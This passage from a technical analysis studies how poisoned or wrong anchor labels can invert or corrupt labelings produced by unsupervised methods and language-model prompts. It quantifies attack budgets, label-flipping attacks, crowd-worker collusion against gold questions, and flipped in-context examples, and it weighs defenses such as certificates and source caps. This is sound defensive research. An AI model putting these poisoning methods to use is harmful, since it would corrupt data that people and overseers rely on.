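where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If 17 of 21 anchors agree, the margin is 13:

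| Attack | Vote before | Vote after |
|---|---|---|
| Change 7 labels | 17 to 4 | 10 to 11 |
| Add 14 labels | 17 to 4 | 17 to 18 |
| Remove 14 labels | 17 to 4 | 3 to 4 |

Removal alone can't reverse a unanimous vote, because no anchors on the other side would be left to win it.

Honest errors reduce the margin before any attack begins. With an agreement rate of q, an informed attacker has to change slightly more than a share q − ½ of the anchors, which is 32 percent for q = 0.82 but only 8 percent for q = 0.58. At q = 0.58, keeping the risk of a chance error below 5 percent takes 105 anchors. Their expected margin is about 17, so changing nine labels typically reverses the orientation.

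Stopping once one orientation leads by a set number of votes saves labels, but it also lets an attacker change the result with fewer poisoned labels. At q = 0.82, a margin of 4 limits the risk from independent errors to 0.23 percent, but an attacker who controls the first four labels can decide the vote. If we expect at most r changed labels, we can require a margin of 2r + 4 instead. The wrong orientation can then win only if it would have reached a margin of 4 without the attack, so the risk stays at or below 0.23 percent. For r = 5, the required margin is 14, which takes about 22 anchors on average without an attack, compared with 6 for a margin of 4.

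Weighting the anchors doesn't necessarily increase the number of changes needed to reverse the result either. Take the earlier example, in which 5 percent of items are positive and the labeling marks 90 percent of the positives but also almost half of the negatives. In a typical sample of 200 random anchors, it marks 9 of the 10 positives and 91 of the 190 negatives. The plain vote favors the correct orientation by 108 to 92, and 9 changes reverse it. Weighting each anchor by its evidence makes positives count about 26 times as much as negatives, so chance is much less likely to reverse the result. But relabeling an unmarked negative anchor as positive then does correspondingly more damage, and 9 changes are still enough.

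With more than two classes, the number of labels an attacker must change depends on the gap between the leading class and the runner-up. Suppose that 14 of the 20 anchors in one group are labeled "4", 3 are labeled "9" and 3 are labeled as other digits. An attacker who changes fours to nines needs six changes to put "9" in the lead. Spreading the false labels evenly over the nine other digits would take about ten changes to displace "4".

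### Three targets within one set of anchors

Suppose we have 50 anchors that all agree with the correct labeling. An attacker could try to invert the whole labeling, redirect the choice to a rival labeling, or invert a single block. Only discriminating anchors count in the second case, and only anchors inside the block count in the third.

| Target | Anchors that count | Labels to change | Labels to add |
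|---|---|---|---|
| Invert the whole labeling | 50 | 26 | 51 |
| Select a rival labeling | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Invert one block | 3 | 2 | 4 |

If the two candidates differ on 10 percent of items, 50 random anchors will include five discriminating ones on average. The two smaller attacks reduce overall accuracy less, but an attacker who cares about one subject may need only that block.

The total number of anchors therefore overstates the protection. To withstand five changed labels wherever they fall, we would need at least 11 agreeing anchors in every block and 11 agreeing discriminating anchors for every choice between candidates. Ten blocks would need at least 110 anchors, even if every honest label is correct.

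### Label-flipping attacks on graph-based learning

Experiments on graph-based semi-supervised learning show that some labels can influence the result much more than others. *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2019) tests attacks on label propagation, a method that links similar items in a network and spreads a few known labels along the links. The attacker could change labels and, in the main experiment, knew the true answers and the method's settings.

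On images of handwritten ones and sevens, changing two or three of 50 labels cut accuracy from 98.46 to about 50 percent. The paper's abstract gives the number as two, and its results section gives it as three. With 1,000 labels, the attacker needed more changes to do the same damage, but still only five (0.5 percent) on the digits and about 30 (3 percent) on rcv1, a text dataset. To overturn a simple vote of 50 unanimous anchors, an attacker would have to change 26 of them, or 52 percent.

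Liu and colleagues explain the difference with a small example. One labeled item lies close to three unlabeled ones, and every other labeled item is far away. Changing its label changes the prediction for all three. Such an item works like the only anchor in a block, so the experiment is relevant to labelings with many blocks that have few anchors each. It is much less relevant to a vote on a single sign, which counts every anchor equally. The outcome also differs, because the experiment's accuracy of about 50 percent is no better than guessing, whereas an inverted labeling of these digits would have scored below 2 percent.

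Which labels were changed mattered as much as how many. Changing random labels, or those of the best-connected items, lowered accuracy only slightly. Hiding the true answers from the attacker didn't help the defender. When Liu and colleagues replaced those answers with the method's own predictions, the attack picked the same items to change in almost every case.

Later work studied graph neural networks, which learn from items and the links between them. Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski's *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs* (2024) tried every possible label change on a tiny version of Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers. The most harmful single change lowered accuracy from about 81 to 64 percent.

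They also found that earlier studies had overstated the strength of their attacks by about 9 percent on average. In those studies, the defender used default model settings and samples with equal numbers from each class. Tuning the model and sampling at random made the attacks weaker. But earlier evaluators had also left the labels used for tuning clean, and poisoning those as well made the attacks stronger.

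Resistance to random noise was a poor guide to resistance against an attacker. One of the defended models was thought to cope with up to 40 percent noisy labels, but Lingam and colleagues severely damaged it by changing 10 percent. They also proved that random changes do the most harm when each class has only one possible false label, as in the example of the fours and nines. These percentages don't transfer to an anchor vote, because a neural network is trained on the labels and one label can affect many of its predictions. Anchors could pose the same danger if they were used for training.

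### Crowd workers who collude

A person who buys anchor labels from many workers may try to screen out bad workers, usually with gold questions, whose answers the buyer already knows. Workers who miss too many are removed from the job.

Screening works less well if workers can tell which questions are gold. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, showed that workers who share information can often identify gold questions, because questions from a small gold set have to be reused more than the others. They simulated this collusion with the logs of two jobs in which workers had classified sentences from political texts. The simulated workers answered the suspected gold questions as they had in the logs and skipped the work on the rest.

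In the first job, with 336 workers, colluders could finish in about a fifth of the original time when gold questions were scarce or each ordinary question needed few answers. Their average accuracy stayed above the 70 percent cutoff. In the second job, with 230 workers and 4.3 percent gold questions, they saved about half their time and lost about 4 percentage points of measured accuracy.

These results assume that every worker colludes. If only 10 percent do, Checco and colleagues estimate that the time saved would be negligible. They also ran an experiment with 244 real workers, some of whom saw markers on the gold questions. When the markers were reliable, workers spent more time on the marked questions but were no less accurate on the others. This suggests that many workers would not exploit the gold questions as colluding workers could in the simulation, although the participants knew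 they were in an experiment.

Neither test involved orienting a labeling, and the simulated workers wanted to save time rather than produce a particular wrong answer. The tests still raise a concern about screening for anchor votes, because malicious labelers who recognize gold questions could answer them perfectly and mislabel the real anchors. A good score would then be weak evidence about their anchor error rate. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), which proposes a way to select gold questions for language-model data, also notes that collusion can defeat them.

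More gold questions make collusion harder but cost money. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4 to 12.4 percent would add 54 percent to the cost of the job. Always showing the least-used gold question made almost no difference. Gold questions that differ every time would work better, if someone can write them.

### Certificates, caps and partitions

The vote margin gives a certificate, which is a proof that no attack below a certain size could have changed the outcome. With a vote of 17 to 4, changing any six labels leaves at least 11 of the 21 anchors on the winning side. Likewise, if the anchors we receive split 17 to 4 and at most six of them are poisoned, the honest labels would have produced the same winner, whatever the attacker knows.

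The certificate guarantees that changing up to a certain number of labels won't change the outcome of the vote, but it doesn't guarantee that the outcome is correct. If all 21 labelers share a misconception, the vote can be unanimous, certified against ten changes and still wrong. The certificate's usefulness also depends on having a believable limit on the number of poisoned labels.

That limit is easier to justify for sources than for individual labels. If seven of the 17 agreeing anchors came from one company, an attacker who takes over that company can reverse the vote. Capping each source's weight reduces this risk. Suppose one company supplies 40 anchors, twelve others supply five each, and all 100 agree. Without a cap, an attacker can win by controlling the large company and three small ones. With a cap of five votes per source, the attacker needs seven companies. The cap discards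 some honest information from the large company, but less if its labelers tend to make the same mistakes. The cap fails if one person can easily pose as many sources.

When labels are used to train a model, one changed label can affect every prediction, so we can't simply count votes. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Levine and Feizi that solves this by dividing the training data into disjoint parts, training a separate model on each and combining their predictions by vote. The rule that assigns items to parts must ignore their labels, so that one changed label can affect only one model. The certificate then again follows from half the vote margin.

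Dividing CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into 1,000 parts guarantees 50 percent accuracy even if 392 labels are changed. Small sets of labels are harder to divide. Gosch and colleagues found that dividing the labels of Cora-ML into 281 parts left about four labels per part, fewer than the dataset's seven classes. Even with 80 parts, accuracy was only about 40 percent, compared with 79 percent without partitioning. They recovered most of the loss by having each part's model label nearby or confidently classified items before the final training.

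Partitioning the anchors doesn't improve an ordinary anchor vote, because each anchor already has its own vote. It can help if the anchors are used to start a search. For example, we could split 50 anchors into ten groups of five, run a search from each group and vote on the results. If the groups are fixed before the anchors are used, a unanimous result would be safe against four changed labels. A direct vote of 50 unanimous anchors would be safe against 24.

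Some certificates analyze the trained model itself. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) calculated exactly how the worst label changes affect very wide neural networks. They found that as an attacker changes more labels, robustness often levels off over a middle range instead of falling steadily. They say their method handles at most 100 to 200 training labels, which would be enough for many sets of anchors.

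### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is another way to certify a complicated procedure. We run the procedure many times, each time flipping every anchor label independently with a fixed probability, and keep the most common result. Since the random flips already hide much of the information in any single label, a few deliberate changes can only have a limited effect on how often each result appears.

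Suppose each anchor label is flipped with probability 0.3 in each run, and one result appears in 99 percent of runs. A worst-case calculation shows that this result would still appear in more than half of runs after any seven changes to the anchor labels, but it doesn't guarantee this for eight. The calculation holds regardless of how the procedure works or how many anchors it uses, but it doesn't account for the sampling error from a finite number of runs.

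The drawback of smoothing is that the procedure must give nearly the same result even when 30 percent of its labels have been flipped, which it usually can't do with a small set of anchors. In the 17 to 4 vote, the correct orientation wins only 89 percent of the randomized runs, and smoothing certifies just one change, while counting the votes directly certifies six.

### Drawing the anchors at random

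An attacker who doesn't know in advance which items will become anchors must poison far more labels than one who does. Suppose 10,000 items already have labels from an outside source that agree with the correct orientation at a rate of q = 0.82. To push agreement below one half, the attacker has to change more than 3,200 labels. Changing 1,000 lowers agreement to 0.72, and a vote of 21 random anchors then picks the wrong orientation about 1.6 percent of the time, up from 0.04 percent. If the attacker knew the 21 anchors in advance, about seven changes would typically be enough.

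The random draw of anchor items should happen after the labeling is final. Otherwise, someone who can influence the labeling might make its errors fall on those items. A random draw also prevents an attack in which all the anchor labels are correct but the attacker has picked items that the labeling gets wrong.

Random selection does not help against labelers who see the anchors after the draw and then supply the labels, because they know which items count. It also does not guarantee enough discriminating anchors, but one can draw these at random from the contested items.

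### Crowds with an unreliable majority

Voting fails when an attacker controls most of the labels, but a few trusted answers can sometimes make it possible to recover the honest minority's information. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) studies raters who judge the quality of items, where most may be colluding and may know how the honest ones behave. Its method uses a small number of judgments, which can be noisy, by the person running the task to find a set of items almost as good as the true best ones. However, the method defines reliable raters as those who agree with that person on average, so it would reproduce that person's misconceptions.

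Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, consider true-or-false items. Each reviewer labels r random items, and a share α of the reviewers are good, with each of their labels wrong independently with probability at most p. The rest may answer in any way. Recovery of almost all the true labels is possible if

α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r

To see why, take any r items, which have 2^r possible sets of answers. Good reviewers give the fully correct set with probability at least (1 − p)^r. Under the condition above, this set makes up more than 1/2^r of all responses, whatever the bad reviewers do. At least one other set must be rarer than 1/2^r, so we can rule it out. Doing this for every group of r items leaves only a limited number of very different labelings. If α is no larger than the threshold, the bad reviewers can make all the sets equally common, and the responses contain no information.

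The table shows the share of good reviewers that must be exceeded.

| Items per reviewer | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 17% | 36% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

The result requires the true values of some items drawn uniformly at random. The number of items needed does not grow with the dataset, but it can be large. With three labels per reviewer (r = 3) and a 5 percent limit on both the share of wrong labels and the risk of failure, the fast algorithm needs nearly 4,000 verified values, ignoring constant and smaller factors. A slower method needs about 240. The number of reviewers must also grow roughly as n^r for n items, so 1,000 items would require roughly a billion reviewers. These requirements make the theorem more a theoretical result than a practical method for labeling projects.

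*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) presents a method that needs far fewer labels per item. PAC ("probably approximately correct") means that the learned rule is very likely to have a low error rate. The method relies on a trusted source that always answers correctly, and the number of questions it asks that source depends on α but not on the size of the dataset.

Suppose that 20 percent of workers are honest (α = 0.2) and each is wrong at most 1 percent of the time. At least 19.8 percent of all workers are then expected to answer any given item correctly, so at most 80.2 percent can agree on a wrong answer. If more than 80.2 percent agree, their answer must be right. Otherwise, the method uses the item as a test: it gets the answer from the trusted source and removes every worker who got it wrong. Colluding workers must either answer correctly or risk removal.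 The proof requires the honest workers' error rate to be below α/16, or 1.25 percent in this example, and few human labelers are that accurate on difficult material.

Under both theorems, the attacker's target becomes the verified answers instead of the crowd. If the trusted source in Zeng and Shen's method gives one wrong answer, the method removes nearly all the honest workers and keeps the colluders who gave the same wrong answer. Meister and Valiant describe a case in which the crowd's responses leave only two possibilities, that every item is true or that every item is false. One verified value determines which is correct, so one poisoned value inverts all the labels. If the method took a majority of 11 verified values instead, the attacker would have to poison six.

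## Anchors used as starting labels, prompt examples or training data

A wrong anchor used as a starting label, prompt example or training data can change the labels of other items, and those changes can alter still more labels. How far the error spreads depends partly on whether the procedure is allowed to revise the anchor. If anchors are used only in a final vote, a wrong one takes one vote from the correct orientation and cannot change how items are grouped.

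### Revisable and fixed anchors

K-means divides points into K groups by repeatedly assigning each point to the nearest group center and then moving each center to the average of the points assigned to it. *Semi-Supervised Clustering by Seeding* (Basu, Banerjee and Mooney, 2002) introduced two versions that start from labeled examples, called seeds, instead of random centers. Seeded k-means uses the labels only to place the first centers, so later steps can move a seed to another group. Constrained k-means keeps every seed in the group given by its label.

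Suppose there are ten points on a line, with class A at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and class B at 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14. Seeds at 1 and 3 are correctly labeled A, seeds at 10 and 12 are correctly labeled B, and a seed at 13 is wrongly labeled A. The initial centers are 5.7 and 11, so the boundary is at 8.3. Seeded k-means then puts all ten points in the right group, including the mislabeled seed. Constrained k-means gets nine right and leaves 13 in A.

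Now suppose most of the seeds are wrong. Points 11 and 13 are labeled A, points 2 and 3 are labeled B, and only the seeds at 1 and 12 are right. The centers start at 8.3 for A and 5.7 for B, with the boundary at 7. Seeded k-means overrules the two correct seeds and labels all ten points wrongly. Constrained k-means keeps those two and gets the other eight wrong. Revising seed labels therefore helps when most are right, but it can discard the few correct ones when most are wrong.

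### How ICM treats its starting labels

ICM searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that break few logical rules. Its starting labels are revisable, and the search by Wen and colleagues goes through these steps:

1. Pick a few items, typically eight, label them at random, and repair any contradictions among them.
2. Draw an item, which may already have a label. Unlabeled items that share a logical rule with labeled ones get extra weight, for example 100 times the normal weight.
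3. Give the item the label that the model finds most probable after reading all the other labeled items.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two items involved and keep the pair with the highest score.
5. Compare the total score U before and after. Accept any improvement. If the score changes by Δ ≤ 0, accept the change with probability exp(Δ/T), where the "temperature" T falls as the search proceeds.

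When Wen and colleagues started with labels for every item, either random or the model's own first guesses, the search often got stuck. With no starting labels, accuracy was near chance because the model had too little context about the task.

The last step makes the search more selective over time. Adding a label that the model gives a probability of 0.9 changes the score by 50 × ln 0.9, or about −5.3, if it doesn't affect the other labels. With the published settings, the search accepts such a change 59 percent of the time at the first step and about 5 percent of the time at step 100. Later in the search, it usually accepts a new label only if that label makes the existing ones more predictable.

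A wrong seed can be corrected in step 3 or step 4. Suppose the model, given all the other labels, assigns the seed's current label a probability of 0.2. Switching the label raises that item's term by 50 × ln(0.8/0.2), or about 69 points, so the search will normally accept the switch. However, this works only if the other labels favor the correct label, and the first new labels depend on the seeds.

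Someone with trusted anchors could change the algorithm so that it never relabels them. This would protect correct anchors but make wrong ones more harmful. Suppose a question has four different answers, and a fixed anchor marks one of the wrong answers True. Two different answers can't both be True, so the repair step has to mark the correct answer False, and the one wrong anchor results in two wrong labels.

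### Starting from entirely wrong labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on TruthfulQA with Llama 3.1 8B, using correct, random or entirely wrong starting labels. Random labels gave about the same average accuracy as correct ones, with slightly more variation between runs. Entirely wrong labels caused a moderate drop but no collapse. Wen and colleagues attribute this robustness to the repeated relabeling, which can gradually correct early mistakes.

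Eight random labels are all wrong in only one of 256 runs on average, but at least six are wrong in 14 percent of runs. The good average performance from random starts is therefore also evidence that ICM can work with mostly wrong seeds on this dataset.

Recovery may have been easier on TruthfulQA than it would be in practice. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues report that the consistency rule for this dataset was built from the true labels. Two answers to the same question had to get the same label if their true labels matched, and opposite labels otherwise. Labeling one answer to a question therefore fixed the labels of all its other answers.

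Their example is a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government. The answers London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all have the same true label. If the model recognizes any one of them as plainly wrong, the rule makes all four False. The rule also makes a labeling with the wrong sign easier to detect, because labeling four contradictory answers True looks implausible to the model.

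This leak could help a lot. Suppose a model judges each answer correctly 70 percent of the time, independently. If the rule ties five answers together, a majority of the five judgments is right 84 percent of the time. The other four judgments could then overturn a wrong seed on one answer. Neither group reports how much of ICM's recovery depended on the leak, so the test doesn't establish that ICM would recover as well without it.

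Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM on two other datasets, using the official code and settings that they had confirmed with its developers. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the search had labeled all 256 items. On the author-gender task, it reached about 65 percent, then fell to about 60 percent. They report that other researchers described similar problems. However, one member of the original team independently replicated its findings with a different model and different code.

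Accuracy on Alpaca probably fell because the labels lost information, not because they were inverted. Inverting labels that are 75 percent accurate would leave 25 percent accuracy, but the observed 46 percent, on at most 256 labels, is within ordinary chance variation of guessing. A later anchor vote could correct inverted labels but not random ones. Stopping at peak accuracy would require reliable labels to detect the peak.

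Computing time also limits how many sets of anchors one can try. Each new label requires the model to process the whole labeled set again, so the work grows with the square of the number of items. Labeling 256 items with Llama 3.1 70B took Shrivastava and colleagues hours on four high-end graphics processors. Voting over ten separate searches, as suggested earlier, would take about ten times as long.

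### Why good seeds may not steer the search

Shrivastava and colleagues found that simple prompts with randomly labeled examples recovered 53 to 93 percent of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labeled ones. On Alpaca, a prompt with one randomly labeled example came within one percentage point of a prompt with correct labels. On grade-school math, accuracy with randomly labeled examples leveled off at about 61 percent, compared with about 68 percent with 16 correctly labeled examples.

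Examples can help even with random labels because they show the model what kind of task it is doing and which words to answer with. The model supplies much of the rest. This explains how a search can start well from randomly labeled seeds, but also suggests that correct labels add less than one might expect. On the author-gender task, however, the model did significantly worse with randomly labeled examples than with none.

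A small model of repeated labeling shows the trade-off. Let x be the share of current labels that are right. Suppose the share in the next round is

x′ = 0.5 + k + c(x − 0.5), kept between 0 and 1

where k measures what the model knows about the task and c measures how strongly it copies the labels in its prompt. The table uses invented values and starts from eight seeds.

| Model | 2 of 8 seeds right: after 1 round, after 5 | 6 of 8 seeds right: after 1 round, after 5 |
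|---|---|---|
| Knows the task, copies moderately (k = 0.1, c = 0.6) | 45%, 71% | 75%, 75% |
| Doesn't know the task, copies moderately (k = 0, c = 0.6) | 35%, 48% | 65%, 52% |
| Knows a little, copies strongly (k = 0.02, c = 1.2) | 22%, 3% | 82%, 100% |

In the first row, both runs approach 75 percent regardless of the seeds. In the second, the influence of good seeds fades along with that of bad ones. In the third, runs whose seeds are less than 40 percent accurate become inverted, and the rest become correct. Random seeds would invert the result in 36 percent of runs, because three or fewer of the eight seeds would be right that often. Anchors with a 10 percent error rate would invert it in about 0.04 percent.

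A procedure that behaves like the first row is safe from bad anchors, but users can't use anchors to correct the model when it misinterprets the task.

The sun-poem task, where ICM did no better than guessing, is an extreme case. Wen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems and counted the one that mentioned the sun as better, but the instructions asked only which poem was better. Mentioning the sun is not part of how the model judges poems. Wen and colleagues do not report testing whether correct anchors would have helped.

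Using anchors in a final vote would not help there, because if the labeling is right half the time, so is its reverse. Correct seeds might help, because a labeling that follows the sun rule throughout could be very predictable. Suppose the model predicts each of 100 labels with probability 0.95 when all follow the sun rule, but with probability 0.80 when they follow its own taste. The sun labeling would then score about 860 points higher. Eight correct seeds could start the search toward that labeling, or the search could relabel them to match the model's taste before it gets there.

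Theory suggests that starting labels have only a temporary influence if the search can revise them. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) studies a search that repeatedly redraws one answer at a time, given all the others, and favors answers that make the whole set more probable. If this search can reach every labeling, its long-run results do not depend on the starting labels. ICM optimizes a close variant of this search's objective.

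A real search may stop before it gets from an inverted labeling to the correct one, because it may have to pass through mixtures of the two that are very improbable under the model. If the mixtures are 20 bits less coherent, they are about a million times less probable, and a search of a few thousand steps may never get past them. The seeds can then determine which labeling the search ends up with. Qiu and colleagues note that this kind of delay can get worse as the search becomes more selective.

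### Random and flipped labels in prompts

Consistently flipped labels can affect a model very differently from random ones, because they describe a clear but reversed rule, while random labels contradict one another. Min and colleagues (2022) found that random labels in a prompt barely reduced accuracy. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Wei and colleagues flipped the labels instead. When all the examples were flipped, the accuracy of large models fell below chance, so they were following the reversed rule. The accuracy of GPT-3 models fell only to about chance.

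According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), training models to follow instructions had weakened their ability to follow flipped labels. Further training on examples labeled with arbitrary symbols restored this ability, although none of those examples had flipped labels.

Recent tests on small open models give mixed results. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with eight examples.

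| Task | No examples | Correct labels | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of movie reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% |
| Whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| Average of eight datasets | 69.5% | 79.3% | 52.8% |

On sentiment, one flipped example lowered performance by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. On question pairs, even flipped examples worked better than no examples, perhaps because they still showed the model what the task was.

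Krishna Kumar concludes that small models cannot reverse their labels, citing an "override rate" of exactly zero. But that rate is always zero, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite. The model's accuracy is more informative, since a score of 47.4 percent on a two-way task means it followed the flipped rule about half the time.

This partial inversion is worse for orientation than a full one, which a few verified anchors could undo. Reversing labels that are 47.4 percent accurate raises their accuracy to only 52.6 percent.

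Other studies found that some small models do follow a reversed rule. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), all the tested models, including two with about 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks that depend on understanding the given text. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model followed flipped labels on tasks with a fixed set of answers when it reasoned step by step. Faulty reasoning in the examples can also lower accuracy, even when their final answers are correct. With 40 such examples, accuracy halved on date questions and grade-school math.

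Correct examples can also shift a model's answers away from what it has learned to expect. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested models on questions about images, some of which contradicted those expectations. With 16 examples, the probability of the correct answer rose sharply on those images but changed little on ordinary ones. Anchors in a prompt can therefore do more than identify a task the model already knows, which would also make wrong anchors more dangerous.

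The mix of labels also matters. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters on tasks such as telling descriptions of dogs from descriptions of cats. Random labels again did little harm, but when all eight examples were labeled "cat", every model's accuracy on dog descriptions fell to 12 percent or less. Qwen3-8B got 42 percent of dog descriptions right with seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label, but none with eight "cat" labels.

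Such a prompt pushes nearly everything into one class rather than inverting the labeling, since the model still gets the cats right. This can happen even if every anchor is correct. When only 5 percent of items are positive, eight random anchors are all negative 66 percent of the time. Including examples from both classes in the prompt is a simple precaution, but an attacker who controls the labels can undo it.

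Liu found that in one of the smaller models, the middle layers represented the right answer almost perfectly before later layers replaced it with the repeated label. A probe on the middle layers might therefore recover an answer that a bad prompt has suppressed.

Krishna Kumar and Liu tested models that are small by current standards, and Wei and colleagues found that larger models followed flipped labels more readily. Llama 3.1 8B partly ignored wrong anchors, but today's largest models may not.

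### Anchors in a joint loss

A joint loss rewards both coherence and agreement with the anchors, and the weight on the anchors determines whether a wrong anchor changes its item's label.

Suppose we subtract w points from ICM's score for every anchor that the labeling contradicts. Suppose also that the model assigns 95 percent probability to an item's correct label, given all the other labels. Switching to the wrong label lowers the original score by 50 × ln(0.95/0.05), or about 147 points, if we ignore the effect on other items. A wrong anchor on this item therefore changes its label only if w is above 147.

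The same threshold applies when the anchor is right and the model is wrong. If the model gives a wrong label a probability of 0.70, a correct anchor needs a weight above 42 to override it. At a probability of 0.95, the weight must be above 147. Any single weight high enough for correct anchors to override a confident mistake also lets wrong anchors override equally confident correct labels.

If anchor errors are independent and the model's probabilities are accurate, Bayes' rule gives the best weight as 50 × ln((1 − e)/e), where e is the anchor error rate:

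| Anchor error rate e | Weight per anchor | The anchor prevails if the model gives the other label less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 230 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 110 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 42 | 70% |
| 0.4 | 20 | 60% |

This rule fails when labelers share errors. Three labelers with e = 0.1 who give an item the same label contribute 330 points together, enough to override a label to which the model assigns 99 percent probability. If all three copied the answer from one source, they should count as one labeler, with 110 points.

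The weight also affects the orientation of the whole labeling. In an earlier example with 100 items, ICM's score was about 270 points higher for the correct orientation than for the inverted one. At 110 points per anchor, wrong anchors would have to outnumber correct ones by three to invert the labeling. With 10,000 items and the same score difference per item, they would have to outnumber them by nearly 250. Correct anchors would need the same margin if the score were higher for the wrong orientation. Qiu and colleagues warn that too many unlabeled items can overwhelm the labeled ones, although their estimate of the right number is a conjecture.

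They also analyze a rule that maximizes accuracy on N labeled items minus a penalty for incoherence:

score = accuracy on anchors − √((2L + log₂ e₀ + log₂(1/δ))/(2N))

Here L is the number of bits needed to describe the labeling under the model, e₀ ≈ 2.718 is the base of natural logarithms, and δ is the allowed chance that the accuracy guarantee fails. With N = 50, δ = 0.05 and a labeling with L = 20, fitting one more anchor raises the first term by 0.02, which is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 1.4 bits to the description. Bayes' rule would give roughly the same weight to an anchor with an error rate of 28 percent. Qiu and colleagues' rule would therefore discard many wrong anchors, but also correct ones that contradict the model. They derived it for correct labels, so it has no guarantee when anchors are wrong.

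Canavan and colleagues tested a combination of CCS and supervised training in which even a tiny weight on the anchors determines the sign, while a larger weight can change the probe itself.

Suppose one of ten anchors is wrong, and the probe matches the other nine. If the probe gives each of its answers a probability of 0.99, the average supervised loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to each anchor's label) is 0.47. At 0.90 it falls to 0.33, because the probe contradicts the wrong anchor less confidently. The CCS loss rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, so if the supervised loss has a weight above about 0.07 relative to the CCS loss, the combined loss is lower for the less confident probe, and the one wrong anchor reduces confidence on every item.

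The probe may instead find a direction that fits the wrong anchor too. A linear probe that reads thousands of activations can usually fit any labels on ten items exactly, so only the CCS loss on the unlabeled items discourages it from fitting a wrong label. Canavan and colleagues used correct labels from an easy dataset, so their experiments do not show how much damage wrong anchors would do.

Training on anchors can influence a model more than including them in a prompt. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested models on whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with "Yes" and "No" swapped. Models that only saw examples in the prompt struggled severely, while fine-tuned models were significantly better at learning the swapped answers. Someone with reliable anchors might therefore prefer training when the model's default interpretation of the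 task is wrong. If the anchors are poisoned, however, training would make it easier to teach the model an inverted rule.

### Self-training that repeats an early error

In self-training, a model labels some items, learns from those labels and then labels more. A wrong anchor can cause errors in the first batch, which the model then learns from before labeling the next. Later labels may appear to confirm the anchor even though they partly derive from it.

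Shrivastava and colleagues observed a collapse of this kind without deliberately adding wrong anchors. They had a model label 512 items, fine-tuned it on those labels, and repeated this with the updated model. This worked well on training sets of about 2,000 items, but on sets of about 30,000, some versions fell to between 50 and 55 percent accuracy after one or two passes through the data. With correct labels, training on the larger sets raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

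Generating all the labels once and training on that fixed set prevented the collapse, because new errors could not feed back into the labels. But it also lost the benefits of relabeling, and for one of the methods it performed significantly worse than repeated labeling on the small sets.

Selecting only the model's most confident labels for the next round was not much better, after two rounds, than using its ordinary predictions. Confident labels were much more accurate than average on TruthfulQA, but only slightly more accurate on Alpaca and grade-school math. A model that has learned a wrong rule may also apply it confidently.

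A safer design keeps each label out of the training data used to predict it. For larger datasets, Wen and colleagues divide the items into several parts and relabel each part with a model trained only on the others. Items whose labels logically constrain one another stay in the same part. A mislabeled anchor then keeps its wrong label only if labels in the other parts lead the model to the same mistake. This protects against isolated errors, but anchors in different parts that are wrong in the same way can still reinforce one another.

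Qiu and colleagues tried another safeguard after their search occasionally collapsed and amplified early noise. They drew half of the new answers using the initial context, rather than relying only on the latest labels. This reduced the collapses but did not stop accuracy from falling late in a run. In their best setting, with a 1-billion-parameter model on grade-school math, runs peaked at 45.9 percent on average and ended at 35.6 percent. If the initial context consisted of anchors, all of them, including any wrong ones, would keep influencing the search until it ended.

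## Checking an orientation and finding the bad anchors

After a vote has settled the orientation, comparing the anchors with the labeling helps to check whether the orientation is right and which anchors are wrong, but it can't fully answer either question.

### What agreement alone can reveal

For a two-way labeling with independent errors, twice the agreement rate minus one equals (2a − 1)(1 − 2e). Suppose only 6 of 20 anchors agree with the orientation we are checking. The agreement rate is 0.3, so the product is −0.4. Two very different situations give this number:

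- The labeling is 75 percent accurate but inverted, so it scores 25 percent as it stands, and a tenth of the anchors are wrong: (−0.5) × 0.8 = −0.4.
- The labeling is 75 percent accurate and correctly oriented, but 90 percent of the anchors are wrong: 0.5 × (−0.8) = −0.4.

Inverting both the labeling and the anchors leaves their agreement unchanged, so high agreement is ambiguous too. It could mean that both are right or that both are inverted. A vote among the anchors can distinguish these cases only if we assume that most anchors are right.

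Medicine has the same problem when researchers compare a new test with an imperfect older one. The US FDA notes in its statistical guidance on studies of diagnostic tests that either test could be at fault when the two agree poorly, and that there is "no statistical solution" to determining which.

### Adding a second anchor source

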